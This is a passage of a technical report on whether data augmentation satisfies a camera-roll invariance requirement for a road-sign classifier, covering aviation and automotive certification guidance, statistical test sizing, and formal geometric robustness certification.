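| Random rotations | 85.54% | 75.99% | 44.71% | 69.89% | 70.12% | 41.01% |
| Worst of 10 rotations | 69.32% | 68.54% | 50.21% | 64.54% | 64.07% | 42.82% |
| Standard pose only | 87.99% | 84.12% | 68.60% | 71.19% | 71.56% | 58.80% |
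| Standard pose and random rotations | 85.40% | 81.82% | 71.09% | 69.55% | 69.59% | 56.88% |

Compared with random rotations, the standard pose raised worst-case accuracy by 16 to 26 points without lowering accuracy on unrotated photographs. But on CIFAR-10, accuracy at the worst angle was still at least ten points below the average, although the method is exact for ideal, continuous images.

Interpolation explains much of the gap. For the CIFAR-10 network with the standard pose only, worst-case accuracy was 34.57% when the test code copied the nearest pixel and 74.49% when it used a smoother method. Training on a mixture of interpolation methods helped, giving between 61.75% and 77.25% with the standard pose. Gandikota and colleagues point out that interpolation artefacts are more common in artificial tests than in photographs of turned objects, which the camera converts to pixels only once.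 The method may therefore work better on real photographs than these figures suggest, but they didn't test that.

Rotation invariance can be exact for point clouds because they have no pixel grid. Gandikota and colleagues standardised each object's rotation by aligning the directions in which it is most spread out with the coordinate axes. They tested PointNet at 256 orientations. With random rotations in training, its accuracy averaged 72.85% and fell to 28.86% in the worst case. Adding the alignment at testing gave 78.45% in every orientation. A network trained with alignment but without random rotations scored 73.51%, so augmentation still helped.

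Using the standard pose reduced accuracy on objects in their normal pose, where PointNet without any rotations scored 85.96%. A model can also learn the pose correction from data, as in the last row of the flip-rate table. Quiroga and colleagues tested one such design, a spatial transformer, and found that it still needed augmentation and did no better than augmentation alone.

### Exact invariance and arrow signs

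Exact methods are a problem for road signs because they can't limit invariance to a small range of rotations. By the chain argument, a classifier that is exactly invariant to every rotation of up to 10 degrees, for all inputs, is invariant to all rotations. It therefore can't distinguish an "ahead only" sign from a "turn left" sign that is the same picture turned by 90 degrees. Rotating each sign to a standard pose that depends only on the sign has the same problem, since both arrows would end up at the same angle.

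The camera-roll requirement is weaker. The class has to stay the same within 10 degrees of the sign's normal position, and it may change somewhere between 10 and 80 degrees. Augmentation over a moderate range suits this well but doesn't guarantee it. Alternatively, the team could estimate the camera's roll from cues such as the horizon or the edges of buildings, and rotate the whole frame back. The arrow would keep its direction relative to the road, and the classifier would only have to tolerate the error in the estimate.

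### Comparing augmentation with built-in methods

Comparisons of these methods reach different conclusions, partly because they measure different things. Quiroga and colleagues compared augmentation with group convolution and spatial transformers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found no significant difference in accuracy. They conclude that augmentation is simpler and adds no computation after training. Gandikota and colleagues found a consistent advantage for enforcing invariance through the network's structure.

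Quiroga and colleagues measured average accuracy on randomly rotated images, whereas much of the advantage that Gandikota and colleagues report is in the worst case. On CIFAR-10, adding the standard pose to random rotations raised average accuracy by about 6 points and worst-case accuracy by 26. A team that wants good average accuracy could reasonably choose augmentation alone, but the results from Quiroga and colleagues are a poor reason to choose it when a model must work at every angle. The methods also differ, since a standard pose can handle any angle, while the group convolutions that Quiroga and colleagues tested handle only quarter turns and reflections exactly.

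The two 2026 comparisons described earlier don't settle the question either. On point clouds, a PointNet++ trained with augmentation did clearly worse than a network with built-in rotation invariance. On ImageNet, GARI-Net barely improved on an ordinary network trained with augmentation, but it encourages rotation structure without enforcing exact invariance, so its small gain is weak evidence about methods that enforce it.

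A team can build in invariance to rotation and size, or undo those changes in the input, because they have known inverses. Many other changes in the operating domain, such as fog, noise or a branch in front of a sign, have no known inverse. For those, a team has to rely on augmentation, more varied photographs, or a penalty for changes in the output, though the penalty can reduce accuracy.

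## Does training with augmentation implement a stated requirement?

Augmentation implements a requirement on the training data. It doesn't implement one on the finished classifier, at least not in the safety engineers' sense of the word, so the team has to show separately that a classifier trained on that data behaves as required.

### What "implements" means

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, and DO-178C is the standard that aviation regulators accept for aircraft software. Under both, engineers break down what the whole vehicle must or must not do into requirements for smaller parts, until each requirement is narrow enough to implement. They link every requirement to the part of the design that implements it and to the tests that check it. These links can be followed in both directions, so a reviewer can find requirements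 that haven't been implemented and code that doesn't trace back to any requirement.

Suppose a team handles camera roll in hand-written code. One function estimates the roll from the horizon, and another rotates the frame back by that angle. From the road-sign requirement, the team derives two software requirements, such as "the estimate shall be within 1 degree of the true roll" and "the software shall rotate each frame by the opposite of the estimate". Each requirement has its own function and tests. A reviewer can read the second function and see how it will treat any frame, including untested ones.

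Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why neural networks don't fit this scheme. The existing standards assume that engineers specify behaviour explicitly and trace it down to the code, but nobody can interpret a network's weights well enough to link one of them to a requirement. A standard check on test quality also stops working. For ordinary software, engineers measure how much of the code their tests exercise, but nearly every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100%.

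*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from the SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing an aviation standard for machine learning, describes the same gap. It states that the low-level design developed by the machine "is not directly traceable to functional needs".

### What takes the place of the design element

With augmentation, the only thing that engineers write in response to the camera-roll requirement is a few lines of training code.

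| | Hand-written roll correction | Rotation augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers write | A function that rotates frames back | Code that rotates training photographs |
| Where it runs | In the car, on every frame | On the training computers |
| What the car uses | The same function | The weights that training produced |
| What a reviewer learns by reading it | How the software treats any frame | How the team varied its photographs |

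The code that traces to the requirement is not in the car, and the weights in the car do not trace to the requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responds to this problem in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning by asking applicants to trace every dataset back to its source, including intermediate versions, and to show that each operation on the data is reproducible. An auditor could then start from the finished classifier, find the exact training run and dataset, and locate the line of code that rotates photographs by up to 30 degrees, which refers to the road-sign requirement.

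This is a complete record of how the team made the classifier, but it leaves open whether rotating the photographs had the intended effect. The gap is easier to see if the team writes a second requirement:

> The training set shall show every sign class at tilts spread evenly between -30 and +30 degrees.

Augmentation fully implements this requirement, and a reviewer can confirm that by reading the code. The road-sign requirement is higher-level, and expecting augmentation to satisfy it relies on a prediction about what training will do.

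Some requirements also arise during training and have no parent requirement. For example, engineers may fill the corners of rotated images with black, although the road-sign requirement does not cover corners. EASA calls these derived requirements and asks applicants to validate them and pass them to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system. Even a corner fill merits this scrutiny, because Engstrom and colleagues found that changing it lowered accuracy significantly.

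### Every roll angle

If $c(x)$ is the class that the classifier reports for image $x$ and $g_\theta$ is a camera roll of $\theta$ degrees, the road-sign requirement is

$$c(g_\theta x) = c(x) \quad \text{for every } |\theta| \le 10, \text{ every class } k \text{ and every } x \in D_k$$

where $D_k$ contains all the images of signs of class $k$ that the camera could take in the operating domain.

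Augmentation helps most with the angles, because the team knows the required range and can sample a wider one. The claim therefore doesn't depend on invariance outside the sampled range, where the experiments gave the worst results.

The team still has to work out the range correctly, because the network's input depends on the tilt of the sign in the image, which can differ from the roll of the camera. Suppose the mounting has slipped by 10 degrees, the car leans by 3 degrees in a bend, and a lorry has knocked the signpost 5 degrees out of line. The sign may then appear tilted by 18 degrees. Sampling rotations of up to 10 degrees would match the wording of the requirement, but if the original photographs show only upright signs, this sign would be well outside the range.

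Arrow signs set an upper limit on the rotation range. On German roads, the arrow for "turn right here" points right, and the arrow for "keep right" points diagonally down to the right, 45 degrees away. If the code rotates both by more than 22.5 degrees, some copies of the two signs will have the same arrow but different labels. A range of 20 degrees for arrow signs would avoid this overlap and still cover the 18 degrees in the example.

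Inside the augmented range, the remaining gap is between being correct at most angles and being correct at every angle. This gap stayed wide when Engstrom and colleagues tested augmented networks on photographs.

### Every sign class

Augmentation code can rotate images from every class, so it can satisfy this part of the data requirement too. But a class with five photographs still has only five originals, however many angles the code generates. If the team turns off rotation for some classes, results from Zhou and colleagues and from Perin and Deny suggest that invariance learned from the other classes will carry over to them only partly.

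The requirement also covers "any road sign in the operating domain", which includes signs the classifier has no class for because they were introduced after training or the team left them out as too rare. The classifier will still assign these signs some class, usually a wrong one, and the requirement is that a roll must not change it. Augmentation never uses these signs, because they have no label to train on. The team could add an "unknown sign" class or explicitly exclude these signs from the requirement, which would at least record the decision.

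### Every image in the operating domain

Augmentation contributes least here. It turns a dry daytime photograph into more dry daytime photographs at other angles.

EASA suggests checking a dataset for completeness by dividing the operating domain into cells along its main parameters and counting the images in each. Four bands of roll, the 43 classes of the German dataset, and four conditions (day or night, dry or wet) would give 688 cells, or 16 per class. If a rare sign has only five photographs, all taken on dry days, augmentation with rotated copies can fill its four dry-day cells, but the other 12 stay empty however many copies the code makes.

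Counting cells can also make an augmented dataset look more varied than it is, since 1,000 rotated copies of five photographs can fill the cells well. Counting original photographs separately avoids this. EASA warns that simple parameters may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list all the possible backgrounds.

The empty cells probably matter, because learned invariance weakens on unfamiliar images, as Azulay and Weiss found for shifts and Moskalev and colleagues found for rotation. Neither study measured camera roll on road signs, so the team won't know how large the gap is for this classifier until they test it.

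### Real camera roll and synthetic rotation

In the formula, $g_\theta$ acts on a camera, while in the training code it acts on a stored image. The two operations differ in more than how the image corners look.

Many systems first detect a sign, cut out an upright box around it and resize the box to a fixed size for the classifier. When the camera rolls, a square sign such as a parking sign needs a larger box. For a sign with sides of length $s$, the box has sides of

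$$s(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)$$

which at 10 degrees is about $1.16s$. After resizing, the sign is therefore about 14% smaller than it was before the roll. If the training code instead rotates the cut-out image, the sign stays the same size and may lose its corners. A round sign has no such change, because its box does not depend on the angle.

A roll of 10 degrees also moves the sign about 105 pixels along an arc if the sign is 600 pixels from the centre of the frame. With a wide-angle lens, which distorts the picture more towards the edges, this movement may change the sign's shape in the image.

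A team can reduce these differences by rotating whole frames before detecting the signs, and by varying size along with angle. Some differences will remain, and the easiest way to find them is to tilt the real camera on its mounting and drive. EASA similarly asks that test data ideally come from real data, with synthetic data as a complement. Rotating the test images with the training code would be a poor test, because any mistake in that code would affect both the training and test images.

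### An average loss and a "shall not"

Training reduces the average loss, which can leave exceptions that the requirement doesn't allow. Suppose the loss for an image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In one network, 99 rotated copies out of 100 have a loss of 0.01 and the last has a loss of 2.3, so the network gives its correct class a probability of only 0.1. The average loss is 0.033. In another network, all 100 copies have a loss of 0.033, or a probability of about 0.97. Both networks have the same average loss in the training log, but only the first misclassifies a sign.

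EASA asks applicants to explain how their choice of loss function relates to their performance metrics, and to set acceptable levels for the model's stability. Any level that allows some changes of class is hard to reconcile with the road-sign requirement's "shall not change the reported class". The SAE International and EUROCAE committee's slides similarly treat safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted error. Anyone following this guidance would probably have to rewrite the requirement with a maximum flip rate for each class. Otherwise a single change of class would fail the classifier, and no finite set of tests could show that it passes.

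### What the guidance documents ask for

None of the main documents treats augmentation as enough to show that a model meets a requirement on its behaviour, although the two aviation documents are more explicit about testing than the available descriptions of the automotive one.

The document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it was first published in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, which ranks below a full international standard. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so it would cover the road-sign classifier. Clause 9 is about deriving AI safety requirements. In ISO's August 2024 draft, Clause 10 covers architectural and development measures, and Clause 11 covers data.

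According to training slides from Jama Software (2025), which sells requirements-management software, Clause 9 asks for traceability from AI safety requirements to their sources and, separately, for justification backed by evidence. It also asks the team to specify the system's limitations over its input space. For the road-sign classifier, those would include the range of tilts and the kinds of image for which the team expects invariance to hold. The best available description of where augmentation fits is a blog post by LHP, an engineering services company, which lists "data augmentation and synthesis" as one stage of a dataset lifecycle alongside verification and validation. A vendor's blog is weak evidence for the exact wording of a standard, but the placement is plausible.

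EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper in March 2024. It names image rotation, flipping and cropping as ways to gather additional data when a dataset is incomplete or unrepresentative, in its section on data collection. It sets these separate objectives for the trained model:

- **LM-10** asks for verification of the model's behaviour against its requirements, and recommends tests based on them. An analysis should confirm that test cases cover every requirement.
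- **LM-12** asks for verification of the model's stability over the whole operating domain, including edge and corner cases. Stability here means how the output responds to expected fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise.
- **LM-13** asks for verification of robustness in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, on inputs from outside the operating domain, and on inputs designed to cause errors. EASA adds that a team could retrain on such inputs to make the model more robust.

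Camera roll could count as a fluctuation in the input under LM-12 or as another parameter of the operating domain, and the choice affects how much testing is needed. EASA asks for coverage of the whole domain for stability, but only of all pairs of parameters for general performance. In the 688-cell example, 172 well-chosen cells include every pair of roll band and class, roll band and condition, and class and condition. The other 516 cells could go untested, and one of them might be a rare sign in the rain at an 8-degree roll, so treating roll as a stability question is the safer reading.

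EASA also warns that a test set may no longer be valid if a team improves its data or training after seeing the results. For example, a team that finds predictions changing at 10 degrees, widens its augmentation and reruns the same test has partly fitted the classifier to that test.

The concept paper is not a regulation, and the formal rules are still at the proposal stage. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA uses the paper's objectives in special conditions for individual projects, and initially does not accept applications with machine-learning items in the two most critical of aviation's software assurance levels. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the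 first part of a two-stage proposal, with three months for comments. EASA (2026) then released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems, and took comments on it until 12 August 2026.

ARP6983 / ED-324 is meant to become the industry standard that supplies the detail. In August 2025 a draft was open for consultation, and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from an earlier ballot and aiming to publish in June 2026. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled data and stay fixed after training, and it excludes the same two most critical levels. The road-sign classifier would meet the first condition.

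The US Federal Aviation Administration has instead worked through individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that advises pilots on cruising altitude. Collins gave the regulator descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process, along with test results showing that the trained model met its requirements. The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the rules. The function was of low criticality, with a pilot always in control, and even then the description of training did not replace the tests.

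### A safety case for pedestrian detection

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York wrote *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), which is voluntary, to help teams build a safety case for a machine-learning component. AMLAS divides the work into stages, from safety requirements through data and training to verification and deployment, and each stage contributes part of the argument. Augmentation belongs to the data stage, along with collecting and pre-processing images. Verification uses data kept out of development.

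Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) applied an earlier version of this process in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. One of their requirements, that the component identify pedestrians whatever their pose relative to the camera, closely resembles an invariance requirement. They derive data requirements from such statements. For example, the images should come from sensors positioned as they would be on the car, and should include a sufficient range of pedestrians and degrees of occlusion.

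The requirement on sensor position is useful for the road-sign case because it would prompt a team to ask whether any of its photographs came from a camera that had actually rolled. The pose requirement is harder to satisfy than the camera-roll requirement because human poses don't fit on a scale from -10 to +10. The team must also justify how much variety is "sufficient". The published case illustrates the method on a public dataset and doesn't show that a regulator accepted the argument for a car on the road.

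### Does a development measure count as an implementation?

Engineers who defend augmentation can point out that hand-written code doesn't prove anything by itself either. A programmer can get the sign of an angle wrong and rotate every frame the wrong way, so the roll-correction function has to be tested too. On this view, augmentation plays the same role as the function. The team chose it because of the requirement, documented it, made it reproducible and set its range wider than the required one, so the claim doesn't rest on extrapolation over angles. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) seems to accept this kind of reasoning, since it recommends that teams explain how they meet the intent of a high-level requirement through a combination of hazard analysis, performance requirements, data requirements and learning approaches. If regulators demanded a readable design element for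 each requirement, they would in effect ban neural networks.

The opposing argument is that augmentation shows what the team intended, not what the classifier does. Suppose a team trains five classifiers with the same code and data but different random starting weights. Four keep their answers under a 10-degree roll, and the fifth changes its answer on 3% of rare signs. "We trained with augmentation" is true of all five, so we can't use it to decide which of them meet the requirement. In practice, image generators trained with ten different seeds behaved differently beyond their trained range. The variation inside the range is likely to be smaller, but no theorem described earlier rules it out for a single network.

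The comparison with hand-written code also fails in an important way. Reading a function gives information about untested inputs, because the same few lines process all inputs, while reading augmentation code gives information only about the training images. Showing that a trained network meets a requirement therefore relies much more on tests than it does for ordinary software, and those tests have to cover the images and classes that augmentation reaches least. The opposing argument is the stronger one for the road-sign requirement. The team can accept it and still use a neural network, but should record augmentation only as a measure that makes the requirement easier to meet.

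If the car rotated each frame back before classifying it, less would depend on testing, because a reviewer could trace that step to the requirement.

### Wording the claim

Suppose the team has rotated its training photographs and not yet tested the finished classifier with a rolled camera. This claim goes beyond its evidence:

> The classifier meets the camera-roll requirement because we trained it on rotations of up to 30 degrees, three times the required range.

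The word "because" implies that the prediction about training is an established fact. The team chose "three times the required range" without measuring anything at that range, though the phrase sounds like a safety margin, as if they had tested a cable at three times its load. The sentence also has no limits on the classes or images it covers.

The evidence can support this one:

> To make the classifier less sensitive to camera roll, we trained it on photographs of all 43 sign classes, rotated at random by up to 30 degrees either way (20 degrees for arrow signs). Most of the photographs show upright signs in dry daylight. We have not yet shown that the classifier meets the camera-roll requirement, and will test this separately with a rolled camera.

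A reviewer can check the first two sentences against the training code and the dataset. The sentence about dry daylight belongs in the claim because it identifies where the tests are most likely to find failures.

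## What evidence would support a claim of invariance over a stated range?

The best practical evidence comes from testing the finished classifier on new signs chosen at random from the operating domain. A sign fails if any roll of up to 10 degrees changes its reported class. If no sign fails, failures are still possible, but the result limits how common they can be. Formal certification can prove that no angle in a range changes the class, but only for one image at a time, and it works best on small networks and simple images.

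A plan for the road-sign camera could have four parts:

| Test | Signs | Roll angles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 3,000 per class, from the whole operating domain | Search from -10 to +10 degrees, in software | Share of signs that fail, for each class |
| Hard cases | Distant, half-hidden, dirty or otherwise unusual signs | Same search | Share that fail, for each condition |
| Tilted camera | A few hundred real signs per class | Fixed rolls of the real camera | Whether the software test matches real rolls |
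| Outside the range | Part of the random sample | 10 to 45 degrees | Angle at which failures become common |

### How many signs

Since no finite test can show a failure rate of zero, the team has to choose a rate it will accept, such as 0.1% of the signs in each class. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all signs of one class would fail. The probability that $n$ independently chosen signs all pass is $(1-p)^n$. If all $n$ pass, the team can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $p$ that would make this result less than 5% likely. The limit is where

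$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. A clean test of 3,000 signs therefore limits the failure rate to about 0.1%. If every class just met that limit, a driver who passes 100 signs a day with a slipped camera could see a changed class about once every ten days.

Each class needs its own 3,000 signs, which makes 60,000 for twenty classes and 129,000 for the 43 German ones. The 95% confidence then applies to each class separately. If all twenty classes failed at a rate of 0.1%, there would be a 64% chance that at least one had no errors in its test. To be 95% confident about all twenty at once, the team can lower each class's chance of wrongly passing from 5% to 0.25%, which takes about 6,000 signs per class.

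One failure raises the limit from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the team would need about 4,750 signs to support the same 0.1% limit. It has to choose the sample size before testing. If it tests 3,000 signs, finds one failure and then adds 1,750 more, a class with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### What counts as a separate case

The calculation assumes independent cases. Suppose a team rotates photographs of 100 signs to 30 angles each and finds no change of class in the 3,000 images. A network that handles a photograph at 4 degrees will probably handle it at 5 degrees, so the extra angles add little evidence. The team has effectively tested 100 signs, which gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. Video frames from one drive past a sign are not independent either, nor are repeated photographs of one signpost.

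There may not be 3,000 examples of a rare sign in the country. With 300 independent examples, the team can claim a limit of 1% and should report that limit. It could also put up copies of the sign at many sites, although staged sites are probably less varied than real ones.

### Which signs

The limit applies only to signs chosen in the same way as the tested ones. If 30 of the 3,000 signs came from wet nights, a test with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 10% in those conditions. The overall limit of 0.1% holds as long as wet nights make up the same 1% of use, which won't be true for someone who commutes in the dark through a rainy winter.

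A team claiming invariance over a range needs a separate sample of hard cases, because predictions flip much more often on unusual photographs. The typicality measure that Azulay and Weiss used is one way to find such photographs. The team should report results on this sample separately, because it deliberately overrepresents hard cases and would overstate the overall failure rate.

### Which angles

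Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) point out in *TSS* that a grid can't cover every angle, because angles are continuous. Suppose a model's prediction for one sign changes only between 6.3 and 6.5 degrees of rotation. A test at every whole degree misses this. Testing 21 random angles between -10 and +10 degrees finds it only 19% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 300 angles. A grid with steps of 0.2 degrees finds it with 101 angles, but testers can't know in advance how narrow the ranges where the prediction changes are.

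A search uses the results so far to decide which angles to try next. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) describes one called GeoRobust, which evaluates the network at the centre of the range of transformations, divides the range into smaller pieces, and keeps dividing the pieces that could still contain the worst result. For a road sign, a search could minimise the margin, which is the score of the reported class minus the next highest score. If the margin is 2.0 at 4 degrees and 0.3 at 6 degrees, the search would try more angles near 6 degrees.

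Testing random angles measures how often a random roll changes the class, while a search looks for any roll that does. Engstrom and colleagues' worst-case results showed that the two methods can give very different results. The road-sign requirement covers every roll, so the team should choose the signs at random and search the angles for each one. The search can still miss a failure, so the 0.1% limit applies only to failures the search can find.

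The team should also test past 10 degrees to measure the margin. If failures stay rare up to 25 degrees, a slightly bent signpost or a car leaning in a corner won't matter much. If they become common at 11 degrees, the classifier barely meets the requirement and would probably misclassify the sign that appeared tilted by 18 degrees in the earlier example. For arrow signs, this test should stop before the arrow starts to resemble another sign.

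### Real tilted cameras

Software can easily rotate thousands of photographs, but checking whether those rotations resemble a real camera roll requires photographs from a tilted camera. One way to do this is to fix two cameras to the same bracket, one level and one rolled by 10 degrees, and photograph the same sign with both at the same moment. The level photograph can then be rotated in software and compared with the tilted one.

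The model will sometimes assign different classes to images of the same sign from two level cameras, because the cameras' lenses, sensors and positions differ slightly. Measuring how often this happens first gives a baseline. If the real roll then changes the class much more often than the software rotation does, the 3,000-sign test underestimates the failure rate. The team should fix the software and test again on new signs.

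If all of this goes well, the team could write:

> We tested 3,000 signs of each class, chosen at random from this country's roads in all seasons. We searched rolls of up to 10 degrees either way and found none that changed the reported class. For each class, we are 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of signs chosen in the same way have a failure that this search would find. Photographs from a tilted camera gave similar results on 300 signs per class.

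### Certifying every angle for one image

Certification covers every angle in a range, whereas testing separate rotated images leaves gaps between the angles tested. It computes limits on the value each pixel can take across the range, and a program called a verifier uses them to compute limits on the network's scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no angle in the range can change the prediction.

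The simplest limits are intervals, which bound each pixel separately. Suppose that as a sign turns by 5 degrees, one pixel brightens steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 while another darkens steadily from 0.8 to 0.2, so their sum is always 1. Interval bounds require only that each pixel lie between 0.2 and 0.8, which allows sums from 0.4 to 1.6. The verifier may then fail to certify the image because of combinations of pixel values that no rotation can produce.

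Linear bounds avoid much of this by expressing the limits on each pixel's value in terms of the rotation angle. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues introduced DeepG, a system that computes these bounds. Their example is one pixel in an image of a handwritten digit rotated by an angle $\varphi$ between 0 and $\pi/4$ radians (45 degrees).

1. Compute the pixel's value at a few sampled angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, it is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
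2. Find the straight line that stays below all these values and as close to them as possible. Here it is $1.07 - 0.90\varphi$. The pixel may still dip below the line between the sampled angles.
3. Calculate a limit on that dip from the fastest rate at which the pixel can change. If a value can't change by more than 2 per radian, for example, it can't move by more than 0.01 within 0.005 radians of an angle already computed. In the digit example, the limit on the dip is 0.10.
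4. Lower the line by that amount, to $0.97 - 0.90\varphi$, which is below the pixel's value at every angle in the range.
5. Find an upper line in the same way, repeat for every pixel, and pass all the lines to the verifier.

Balunović and colleagues tested this on networks they had trained with both augmentation and adversarial noise. The table gives the share of correctly classified images, from a set of 100 test images, that they could certify. The MNIST network had 9,618 neurons and the CIFAR-10 network had 45,216.

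| Images and range of changes | Interval bounds | DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels each way | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST, rotation up to 5° with changes in size, contrast and brightness | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° with shearing | 0.0% | 54.2% |

DeepG took much longer on larger networks. It certified 91.1% of images for rotations of up to 2 degrees on a network with 312,000 neurons, averaging 528 seconds per image. On a network with 558,000 neurons, it certified 82.2% and took 1,652 seconds per image. The larger network classified only 40.2% of ordinary photographs correctly.

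### What certification shows about augmentation

Balunović and colleagues also compared training methods. They trained an MNIST network on random shifts of up to 4 pixels and tried to certify it for shifts of up to 2 pixels, so the training range was twice the range to be certified, much as in the road-sign example. They also attacked each network with random shifts.

| Training | Images with a harmful shift found | Images certified |
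|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Augmentation | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| Adversarial noise | 45.5% | 20.2% |
| Augmentation and adversarial noise | 1.0% | 77.0% |

Augmentation greatly reduced the failures that random testing could find. But for about half the images, testing found no harmful shift and verification couldn't prove that none existed. Some of those images may be safe, because a verifier can fail to prove safety when the limits it computes are too loose. Training with adversarial noise helped because a verifier represents uncertainty about a shifted image much as it represents noise in the pixels. A team that intends to certify its classifier therefore has a reason to train with more than augmentation.

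### Certification by smoothing

Li and colleagues instead certify a smoothed classifier, which runs an ordinary network on many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common class.

Brightness is an easy case. Suppose the smoothing adds a random amount of brightness with standard deviation $\tau$. If someone has already brightened the image by $b$, the copies cover nearly the same brightness levels as before, only moved along by $b$. The share of votes for each class can therefore change only so much. If the top class has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other class at most $p_B$, the answer stays the same whenever

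$$|b| < \frac{\tau}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\tau = 0.3$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the class can't change for any $b$ below about 0.38.

Rotation needs extra steps because it blurs the picture slightly. Rotating an image by 15 degrees twice gives a different image from rotating it by 30 degrees once, so moving along the range of angles doesn't work as it does for brightness. The method for rotation is:

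1. Smooth the classifier with random noise in every pixel.
2. Rotate the image to several hundred angles across the range, such as 556 for CIFAR-10.
3. At each angle, estimate the class probabilities from up to 10,000 noisy copies, and use a similar formula to calculate how far the pixels can move before the answer could change.
4. Use a much finer grid and a limit on how fast pixels change to calculate the furthest that any rotation in the range can be from the nearest sampled one.
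5. If that distance is smaller than the safe distance at every sampled angle, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer throughout the range.

The fine grid takes little compute because using it only involves comparing images, not running the network. The method certified and correctly classified 97.4% of MNIST digits for rotations of up to 50 degrees. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it reached 70.6% for up to 10 degrees and 63.6% for up to 30 degrees, and on ImageNet it reached 30.4% for up to 30 degrees. These percentages count misclassified images as failures, so they aren't directly comparable with the DeepG percentages above.

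Each certificate has a small chance of error (0.1% in these experiments) because the class probabilities are estimates. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a car would have to run the network on many noisy copies of every sign. Under random rotations, the smoothed classifier classified 37.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 40.0% for an ordinary network with no certificate.

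### Certification in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made certification much faster, but large images and realistic camera movements remain difficult. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) replaced DeepG's slowest steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. Certifying an MNIST digit for rotations of up to 30 degrees took 0.40 seconds instead of 211, though part of the speedup comes from different hardware. The networks had four to seven layers, and each result covers 100 images.

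| Images | Rotation | Correct without rotation | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10 | up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 1.90 s |
| TinyImageNet | up to 5° | 59% | 18% | 3.73 s |

Splitting the range of angles into small pieces was essential. On MNIST, pieces of 6 degrees gave 86% and pieces of 1 degree gave 98%. Interval bounds require far smaller pieces, even when the network is trained to suit those bounds, as in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022). A network trained that way reached about 13% on TinyImageNet for rotations of up to 5 degrees, but classified only 26% of unrotated photographs correctly.

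Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, come closest to the road-sign requirement. They model how the image of a flat object, such as a stop sign, changes when the camera moves, and derive linear bounds from that geometry. They applied the method to existing networks from a verification competition and, for camera rolls between 0 and 5 degrees, certified 61% of MNIST digits and 69% of CIFAR-10 photographs, but none of the German road signs.

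The zero means that certification currently provides no support for a claim of invariance in these road-sign networks, not that every road sign fails under a roll. The verifier ran out of time on 178 road-sign cases across the six kinds of movement tested, and linear bounds include some images that no camera could record. A runway-visibility classifier, which its developers had trained without robustness in mind, did little better, with 1% of images certified for rotations of 1 degree.

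Most other camera movements were harder than roll, although sideways shifts of up to a metre were easier. When the camera tipped up or down by as much as 5 degrees, Durand and colleagues certified only 5% of the digits and 10% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They suggest that roll is easier than tipping partly because training often includes rotated images. A slipping mount may tip the camera as well as roll it, so the team should check which movements the requirement needs to cover.

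Researchers are also developing ways to certify scenes with several moving parts. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) covers systems that steer using camera images in which several objects change at once. A sign hanging tilted from one bolt in front of an upright street would need a similar method.

Even a perfect certificate covers only one photograph and the rotated versions of it that the formula describes. A team that certifies photographs of 3,000 randomly chosen signs of a class no longer has to worry about angles the search missed, but it still has to use the $3/n$ limit for all the other signs. It also still needs to test with the tilted camera, because a certificate for software rotation doesn't cover effects the software leaves out.

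### Checks while the car is driving

The test results apply only while the car stays within the tested conditions, and run-time checks can detect some departures from them. The simplest check uses a roll sensor. If the team tested up to 10 degrees of roll and the sensor can be wrong by 1 degree, the system should act when the sensor reads 9 degrees, for example by rotating the frame back or warning the driver that sign recognition is off.

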